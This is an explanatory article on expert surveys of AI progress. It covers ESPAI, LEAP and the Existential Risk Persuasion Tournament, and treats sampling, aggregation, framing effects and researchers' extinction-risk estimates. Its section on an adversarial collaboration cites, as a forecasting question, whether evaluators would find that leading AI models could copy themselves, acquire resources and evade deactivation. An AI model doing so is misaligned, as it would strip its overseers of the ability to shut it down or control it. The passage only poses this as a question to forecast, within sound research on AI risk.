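# Expert surveys as forecasts of AI progress, and which of them deserve trust

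## What an expert survey on AI measures

In an expert survey on AI progress, researchers ask many people who know the field the same questions about future machines and combine the answers into a date or a probability. As early as 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, and their median guess put human-level computing 50 years away. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), last updated in January 2024, lists 20 such surveys. The dates from these surveys are among the most quoted figures on the future of AI.

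Two recent survey results look hard to reconcile. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In April and May 2026, a different group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. LEAP is a fixed panel that has answered regular surveys since 2025. Its experts' median answer was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters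 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

AI advanced greatly between the 2023 and 2026 surveys. While the 2026 survey was still open, METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The experts surveyed in 2026 still named a later date than those surveyed in 2023, though one might expect experts who had seen such systems to name an earlier one.

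One difference between ESPAI and LEAP is who took part. ESPAI received 2,778 responses to an open invitation to published authors. LEAP's organisers chose their experts, 339 of them at the launch. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists economists and policy specialists among them as well as AI scientists.

The definitions differed too. HLMI covers physical work, and ESPAI's respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption. LEAP's AGI covers only non-physical work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks. It may cost up to five times as much as human labour, but it must be on sale. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability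 first exists from when products use it, and LEAP's definition is closer to the second. But LEAP's definition is easier to meet in scope and price, so the definitions mostly make the difference between the surveys' results harder to explain.

Method accounts for more of it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, rather than asking directly when AGI will exist. This is a metaprediction, a forecast of what other people will say, and it is useful when an outcome is hard to judge directly. The median expert gave 80%. The year 2050 came from a conditional forecast, in which panelists named a year on the assumption that such a majority forms. Someone who held both median answers would put the probability of a majority by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The conditional answers reach 75% in 2065, which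 suggests that this person would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. The figure comparable with ESPAI's 2047 is therefore probably later than 2050, and it concerns agreement among panelists, which could lag behind the technology.

The two dates therefore cannot show that experts grew more cautious. A better test is to ask the same people the same question twice. LEAP did this in 2025 and 2026, asking how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among experts who answered in both years, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

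### One survey from invitation to headline

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes the full questionnaire and accompanying letter from its 2012 and 2013 survey, which makes the survey easy to follow.

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people it can invite, so nobody outside it can affect the result. "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" combined four lists: 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 111 people at two meetings on AGI, about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

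Each person then got an email and up to two reminders. In the letter to the most-cited authors, the surveyors mentioned that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence and urged people to answer even if they thought the exercise misguided. In all, 170 of the 549 people invited took the survey, a response rate of 31%. The rate was 65% at the AGI meetings and 10% in the Greek association, whose members the surveyors could reach only through a mailing list.

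Uneven response rates matter because of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, declined in writing: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents to reply and got three answers, too few to show whether the majority who had not responded held different views.

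The question defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human". ESPAI uses the same abbreviation for a harder standard. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so this forecast was also conditional. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI, which is the fixed-probabilities format. A fixed-years question instead asks how likely the event is by a given year. The two formats are logically equivalent, but people answer them differently. A change in answers caused by wording or format that should not matter is called a framing effect.

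HLMI in this sense is also hard to score. A resolvable question has stated rules for judging later whether an answer was right. In this survey, one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and the authors conceded that it might have been better to specify "most".

Respondents gave a year between 2012 and 5000, or ticked "never", for each of three probabilities. For the 50% point, the median was 2040 and the mean 2081. The mean is much later because a few people named years centuries away, and nobody could offset them by naming a year in the past. Both figures leave out the "never" answers. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% point, but 28 did for the 90% point, so the 90% median of 2075 describes only those who gave a year for it.

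Later surveys combine answers differently. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points. The curve, a gamma distribution, gives that person's probability that the event has happened by any year t. If F₁(t) is the first person's curve and there are N people, the pooled distribution is the plain average:

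P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which the pooled probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has arrived reaches 50%. If one respondent thinks HLMI by 2040 is 90% likely and another thinks it is 10% likely, their pooled forecast for 2040 is 50%, which neither of them believes.

Müller and Bostrom's headline result was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040 to 2050. Attendees of AGI meetings made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered, and their median date for an even chance was 2040. The medians of the other groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. If all the groups had responded at the same rate, the overall median of 2040 would probably have been later, even with the same individual forecasts.

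### Three uses of the same answers

Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" rather than to get well-founded predictions. Readers have still used the 2040 date as a prediction, and much of the argument about expert surveys comes from confusing the different purposes they can serve.

One purpose of an expert survey is to record what a profession believes. This requires respondents who resemble the profession, whether or not their beliefs are correct. In ESPAI 2023, for example, 70% of respondents thought society should give more priority to research on AI safety, and no later event can prove that figure wrong. In 2016, Grace and colleagues checked how representative their respondents were by comparing them with a random sample of 399 people who had not replied. Differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin were small. This is decent evidence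 that the sample was not lopsided in those respects, though the two groups could still have differed in opinions that those traits do not track. The comparison does not test whether machine learning researchers can forecast 40 years ahead.

Surveys can also be used to forecast events, and for that purpose only accuracy matters. Grace and colleagues state that their participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. A few superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, might do better, but their answers wouldn't show what AI researchers think.

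A survey can also show how much experts disagree. LEAP's experts estimated what share of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of them said more than half, and another quarter said less than 10%. Murphy and colleagues calculated that, across their questions, differences between experts made up 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. A median reported alone leaves out this information. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses an example to show why disagreement matters in practice: if 30% of experts expect an aeroplane to explode and 70% do not, the lack of consensus does not justify boarding.

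A survey can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another. Müller and Bostrom's sample was a weak guide to the AI profession as a whole, but it revealed a real split between two of the groups surveyed. The AGI group gave a median probability of 90% that machines would surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. This contrast is much more reliable than the 2040 date because it does not depend on how many people from each group replied.

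### Surveys before 2022

The surveys of this period record what respondents thought before ChatGPT, and republishing a forecast date from one of them does not make it current.

The early surveys went to enthusiasts. For *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) questioned people at a 2009 conference on AGI about several milestones, including passing the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human. In *AGI-09 Survey*, its summary of the results, AI Impacts warns that people who attend such conferences are probably selected for optimism about AGI.

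Müller and Bostrom surveyed a wider group, but not wide enough for their critics. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) pointed out that only 29 of their 170 respondents were leading AI researchers by citation. According to Walsh, 80 fellows of the main American AI association answered a 2016 survey by Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher. Two thirds of them placed superintelligence more than 25 years away and a quarter said never, but the survey offered only four broad answer options, so its results are hard to compare with those of other surveys.

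Walsh kept Müller and Bostrom's definition and put the question to AI conference authors, robotics specialists, and readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. The AI authors' median was 2061, while the readers' was 2039, one year before Müller and Bostrom's 2040. Differences in who was surveyed cannot explain the whole gap between 2040 and 2061, since even the most-cited authors in the earlier survey had said 2050.

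Expert surveys began sampling large groups of published authors in 2016, when Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, to take the first ESPAI. Some respondents were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They put it 122 years away, compared with 45 years for HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences, which also recontacted the people who had answered in 2016.

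| Survey | People asked | Number who answered | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Attendees of an AGI conference | 21 | 2040 (Turing test) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two conference groups, Greek AI association, most-cited authors | 170 of 549 | 2040 (most professions) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 of 1,634 | 2061 (every task, more cheaply) |
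| Walsh, 2017 | AI authors; robotics experts; news readers | 200; 101; 548 | 2061; 2065; 2039 (most professions) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 of 2,652, of whom 296 gave usable forecasts | 2060 (over 90% of economically relevant tasks) |

From 2016 on, the researchers' dates are close to 2060. Grace and colleagues took the match with Walsh as a sign that their result held beyond machine learning. But the definitions in the last column differ considerably in difficulty, and respondents who read them closely should have put "every task, more cheaply" well after "most professions". Either differences between the samples happened to cancel out the expected gap, or many respondents were answering a vaguer question about when human-level AI will arrive.

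The people Zhang and colleagues surveyed twice give another reason for caution. The researchers could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in the 2019 survey, while the new sample's forecast was almost the same as the 2016 one. The group was so small that the change was not statistically significant.

### Three positions

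There are three main views on how far to trust experts' survey answers. Some people trust large surveys of published researchers because, as Grace and colleagues argue, people familiar with the technology and its past progress are among the best placed to make educated guesses about it. Others prefer standing panels that answer questions whose outcomes can be checked later. Murphy and colleagues hope to use such panels to bring precise, falsifiable forecasts to a debate full of bold claims. Sceptics give survey answers little weight as forecasts. They can cite *How We're Predicting AI*, in which Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

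## The case for large surveys of published researchers

The latest large survey of published AI researchers, the fourth round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), came out in September 2026. Its results are based on answers from 1,580 people, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main figures. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. The median probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 10%, up from 5%.

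AI Impacts has kept most of its questions the same since 2016, so the four rounds show how opinion has moved.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

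Respondents have put full automation of labor (FAOL) decades later than HLMI in every survey, although the two definitions are close. In 2016 they put HLMI 45 years away, and at the end of 2024 they put it 18 years away. The forecast changed most between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, after ChatGPT launched.

Researchers were only somewhat more worried in 2024 than in 2023, although the extinction figure doubled. Many people answer such questions in round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few answers change. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used in both years, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%, and the average answer rose from roughly 16.6% to 18.2%.

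People who quote the new median also tend to shorten the question. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described it in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". His institute warns that superintelligence built with current methods would end in catastrophe. But the question also covers outcomes in which people survive and permanently lose control of their future. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster, and Grace thinks the extinction share may be low.

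The 2024 answers are also older than their publication date suggests. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024, about 21 months before publishing them. When AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer data in July 2025, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the results "should be out soon", but they took another 14 months. Until then 2047 remained the figure to cite, and Sarma and colleagues still used it in April 2026. The delay weakens the answers as a forecast, because respondents could not account for anything that has happened in AI since, but it doesn't affect their use as a record of what researchers believed in late 2024.

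### Why ask thousands of authors

Grace's case for ESPAI is mostly about bias. The organisers' choice of experts can bias a survey, as can the experts' decisions about whether to answer, and AI Impacts tries to limit both effects.

AI Impacts invites everyone who published at certain leading venues in a given year, provided it can find an email address. Outsiders can check that list against the published proceedings and argue about whether these are the right venues. A list based on the organisers' own judgement of who is an expert is harder for outsiders to challenge. Grace makes this complaint about a more recent survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents than ESPAI 2023 but whose organisers selected the population themselves and did not make the selection transparent. Mistakes are still possible when applying a rule. In 2024, AI Impacts had to drop 472 of its 2,052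 responses, nearly a quarter, mainly because it had invited those people by mistake.

The invitations are deliberately vague. In 2023, AI Impacts told recipients that the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. By contrast, Müller and Bostrom's letter about a book on superintelligence could attract people who cared about that subject and put off people who thought it silly. However, the ESPAI emails also named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about risk.

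A $50 payment may also attract people with no strong views on the long-term future of AI, who otherwise have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. AI Impacts estimated that the median respondent needed 16 minutes.

The table above is worth reading because the surveys repeated their wording. If the organisers had improved their definition of HLMI between rounds, nobody could say how much of the move from 2060 to 2047 came from the new definition. AI Impacts even kept a mistake in the HLMI question. Respondents who get the fixed-years format usually give probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but for HLMI the last figure is 40. Grace and colleagues explain that an earlier survey introduced the 40 by accident and that they kept it for consistency.

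Critics have asked whether the results are meant to please the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both also support work on risks from AI. Grace replies that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, and that much of it goes towards paying respondents in order to reduce bias. A better answer is that outsiders can check the work. The team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and released the anonymised answers with the full set of questions. In December 2024, AI Impacts also published a reanalysis of the 2023 round with open-source code, so readers can try other ways of combining the answers.

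### How the 2023 survey ran

The 2023 round is the largest of the four and the best documented. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, because it shared the address list with another survey. In 2023 it stopped halving the list and added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The team collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them.

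Before sending out the survey, the team tested its questions by having people say aloud what they thought each one meant and how they were arriving at an answer. AI Impacts did several rounds of these interviews, with computer science graduate students and others, for the questions that were new in 2023. The method can show that a reader has understood a question differently from its author, which the finished answers often cannot. Even so, Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood a block of questions about how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, half as much research effort and so on. A surprising number of people answered 0% or 100%.

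AI Impacts also tested whether paying people was worth the money. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it put the addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. Because the order was random, a large difference in response rates had to come from the money. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, and AI Impacts then extended the offer to everyone, including the second group.

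The main invitations went out on 15 October 2023, after an advance notice. Four reminders followed before the survey closed on 24 October. About 1,600 of the emails bounced. People at 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 addresses answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

Software then randomly assigned half of the respondents to the fixed-years format and half to the fixed-probabilities format, and they kept that format throughout to avoid confusion. Again at random, some got the question about HLMI, which yielded 1,714 usable answers, and others got the one about FAOL, which yielded 774. Everyone also got questions about four narrower tasks drawn at random from a list of 39, such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee or writing a song good enough for the US Top 40. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose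 to. For each task, respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities.

### Why a question with few answers was not a question that many skipped

Of the 2,778 people who took part, only 655 answered one of the questions about extinction, and readers may conclude that the other roughly 2,100 refused. That would be a serious problem, because people who think the question absurd would probably be the first to skip it, leaving an unusually worried group.

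The other 2,100 respondents never saw that version of the question. To cover many topics in 15 minutes, AI Impacts sent most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. If 2,778 people each receive four of the 39 tasks, each task reaches about 285 people. After the team discarded incomplete and impossible answers, such as probabilities that fall over time, about 250 estimates per task remained.

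Random assignment does not depend on anyone's opinions, so a random quarter of the respondents should hold roughly the same range of views as all of them. The cost is precision. For a share p among n randomly chosen respondents, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Of the 655 people who were asked about extinction within 100 years, 41% gave it at least a 10% chance, with a margin of error just under 4 percentage points. If AI Impacts had put that version of the question to everyone, the margin would have been about 2 points, but there would have been no room for the other two versions. For a task with 250 estimates, the margin on a share near one half is about 6 points. The results are therefore fairly precise even though each respondent answered only some of the questions, but this doesn't show that respondents resemble the people who ignored the email.

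Respondents rarely skipped questions they were shown. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, about when machines could fully take over the job of AI researcher, got answers from 90%. The three versions of the extinction question got 2,637 answers in total, or 95% of all respondents.

Grace also considers a worst case, in which everyone who dropped out before the end or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried people in the sample. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

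### What the researchers said

In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. The 50% date had moved too far since 2022 for chance to explain the shift. The wider invitation list does not explain it either, because researchers from the two original conferences and those from the four new venues gave HLMI dates only about three months apart.

AI Impacts had a cross-check on the HLMI date, because it also asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same speed, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI in the direct question. The comparison is loose, since machines could match people in half of all research areas long before they could do every task. Still, it suggests that respondents'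 long-range answers were at least consistent with the progress they had seen in their own areas. Sixty percent also said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, which would make the 19-year estimate too long.

Respondents expected most of the narrower tasks much sooner, giving all but six of the 39 at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. They gave even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and the same odds that it could fine-tune an open-source language model, both without further human input.

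These task dates moved far less than the HLMI date. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Nearer dates have less room to move, but the HLMI forecast lost about a third of its remaining time in a little over a year, and most tasks lost nowhere near as large a share. Perhaps the respondents had changed their minds more about AI in general than about specific tasks such as folding laundry. Even more oddly, of the 18 tasks for which Grace and colleagues compare dates with the 2016 round, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, while HLMI had an earlier one.

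The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years.

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes for people were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts asked about the worst outcomes in four questions. Every respondent got the first question below and one of the other three, chosen at random.

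| What respondents gave a probability for, 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If HLMI exists, its long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
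| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The range of 38% to 51% in the last column is one of the survey's most quoted results. AI Impacts treats the similarity of the four results as a sign that the finding is robust. The general point holds up, because at least half of respondents gave 5% or more however the team worded the question.

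Respondents gave a higher median and mean probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI by any route, even though the first risk is part of the second and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, and the gap between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance. But Grace argues elsewhere in the *FAQ* that if one group puts a narrower risk at 5% or more, the broader risk must be at least 5% too. By that reasoning, the answers about losing control imply at least 10% for the broader risk, while the people asked about the broader risk said 5%. A range of about 5% to 10% is a fairer summary of the 2023 medians than either number alone.

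Respondents have not grown steadily more worried as the forecast date for HLMI has moved closer. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years closer, but the share giving at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. Optimism has declined more clearly over the longer run. The median probability of extremely good outcomes was 20% in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues and 10% in 2022 and 2023. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three surveys.

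Support for giving AI safety research more priority has grown in every round, from 49% in 2016 to 68%, 70% and, in 2024, 72%, but only a minority favor slower progress. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked respondents in 2024 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower, and 29% the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

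Most researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern in the next 30 years. Less than half thought the same about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Someone can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes, so survey results depend heavily on whether researchers are asked for a probability or a priority.

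### What AI Impacts claims for the answers

Grace is confident about the survey as evidence of what researchers believe. It shows that some people who work in AI are worried about it threatening humanity's existence. People used to say that nobody in the field was, which would have been a reasonable source of comfort to the public if true. The finding would hold even if the sample were extremely biased. About 58% of the 2,704 people who answered the question on HLMI's long-run impact gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is more than 1,500 published authors. If every researcher who ignored the invitation had put the chance at zero, those authors would still make up about 8% of everyone the emails reached.

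The claim that the *median* researcher puts the risk at 5% or more depends on a reasonably representative sample. Grace's best evidence for this is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. People with a cause to promote cannot have produced that group's median.

AI Impacts claims much less for the survey as a forecast. The first weakness Grace lists is that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", and Grace says readers should treat them as rough estimates. In the paper on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues doubt the predictions because respondents disagree so widely on many questions that most of them must be far from the truth, and because their answers depend heavily on how questions are framed.

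Grace argues that publishing dates is worthwhile because nobody can avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to regulate a technology or rush it forward is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, and it is better to hear the guesses of many well-informed people than to rely on the unspoken guesses of whoever makes the decision. This is a good argument against ignoring the survey, but it does not show that AI researchers' guesses are better than other explicit forecasts, and Grace and colleagues do not say they are. They recommend combining surveys with trend extrapolation, economic models, prediction markets and professional forecasters. Grace also does not think that policymakers should act on the exact numbers. The *FAQ* suggests that the response to a worrying estimate should often be urgent and more dedicated study of the problem.

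In 2023, some of those other forecasts were fairly close to 2047. Grace and colleagues list a median of 2039 from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. This rough agreement is weak support for 2047, because the events being forecast differed from HLMI and from each other, and everyone involved was following the same news about AI. The agreement also did not last, as the Metaculus median had dropped to 2031 by 2025.

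The most hopeful argument for the combined dates is that a crowd can be more accurate than its members. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other fields, but they leave open whether this holds for AI. Averaging works when errors point in different directions, so one person's excessive optimism cancels another's excessive caution. A larger sample does not reduce errors that most respondents share, whether they come from a question's format or a habit of underestimating the field. Sarma and colleagues add that experts have no track record on AGI, so nobody can yet measure such errors and correct for them.

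## The case for standing panels with checkable questions

ESPAI surveys a new group of respondents each round and pays them the same whether or not their forecasts come true. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, gives them questions with written rules for deciding what happened, and awards prizes for accuracy.

Murphy and colleagues argue for this design by listing the weaknesses of earlier surveys. A one-off survey cannot track how anyone's opinion changes. If a question is vague, two people with opposite forecasts can both claim to have been right. Busy people may answer carelessly, and others may state what they want rather than what they expect. The hardest problem is that nobody can check a forecast about 2050 in time to use it. LEAP's organisers hope to get around this by also asking the same people about the near future, finding out who forecasts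 it well, and looking at what those people expect in the long run.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, compares the idea to the way economists track inflation expectations. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he points out that professional forecasters have answered regular surveys on inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Policy debates about catastrophic risk also depend on probabilities, but participants rarely state theirs.

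### The 2022 tournament

The institute tried much of this approach in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and most of the others in nuclear, biological or climate risks. Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing a year in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency.

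Tournaments normally reward accurate forecasts, which is impractical when the question is about the year 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned a few months before the XPT that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer those predictions were to what those groups actually forecast. This rewards people for understanding other views, and people who do so may or may not be more accurate about 2100.

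The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. They counted an event as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive, and as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put experts and superforecasters in separate teams to discuss and revise their answers. Next, they merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to try to persuade each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words in total. Everyone answered the questions on existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions.

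The median forecasts for AI come from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

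The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. General pessimism among people who study disasters seems unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups put extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Karger notes that forecasters can get a base rate for asteroids from the historical record but have no such record for AI.

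The two groups were closer on what to do. When the organisers asked each group how it would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to show that they were wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

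Tiredness is a simpler explanation for at least part of the failure. About half the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants said afterwards that they were putting in less effort by the time the two groups met, months into the tournament.

The reciprocal scores seem to favour the superforecasters, but the evidence is weak. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may reflect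 how well they know each other's views more than how well they predict events.

### Searching for questions that would settle the matter

If experts and superforecasters disagree about 2100, a question that resolves by 2030 might show which group has the more accurate view of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in a follow-up project with 22 people, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The "concerned" group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Participants each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments well by the end.

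For each candidate question, participants said how likely the event was and how their view of AI risk would change if it happened or didn't. The groups started about 25 percentage points apart, and learning the answer to the best question would have closed only about one point of that gap on average.

Short-term questions can still change minds when something surprising happens, even though neither side expects them to. One of the questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The sceptics thought this had about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, but said that if it did, their estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The expected change is only about 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 percentage points because they thought the event was so unlikely.

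The groups also disagreed less about AI's abilities than about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next 1,000 years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%.

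The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk. This first evidence gives little support to LEAP's organisers, who hope that accuracy on near-term questions will show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

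### How LEAP recruits and rewards its panel

LEAP's organisers wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They drew up lists for four groups:

- computer scientists, from the most-cited authors in AI and the authors of top-rated conference papers;
- economists, mainly those who publish on AI and technology or attend conferences on the economics of AI;
- people in the AI industry, from contributors to leading models and employees of well-funded companies;
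- policy specialists, from research staff at institutions that lead the debate on AI.

They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invited experts recommend others. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on policy. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had participated diligently in the institute's earlier studies.

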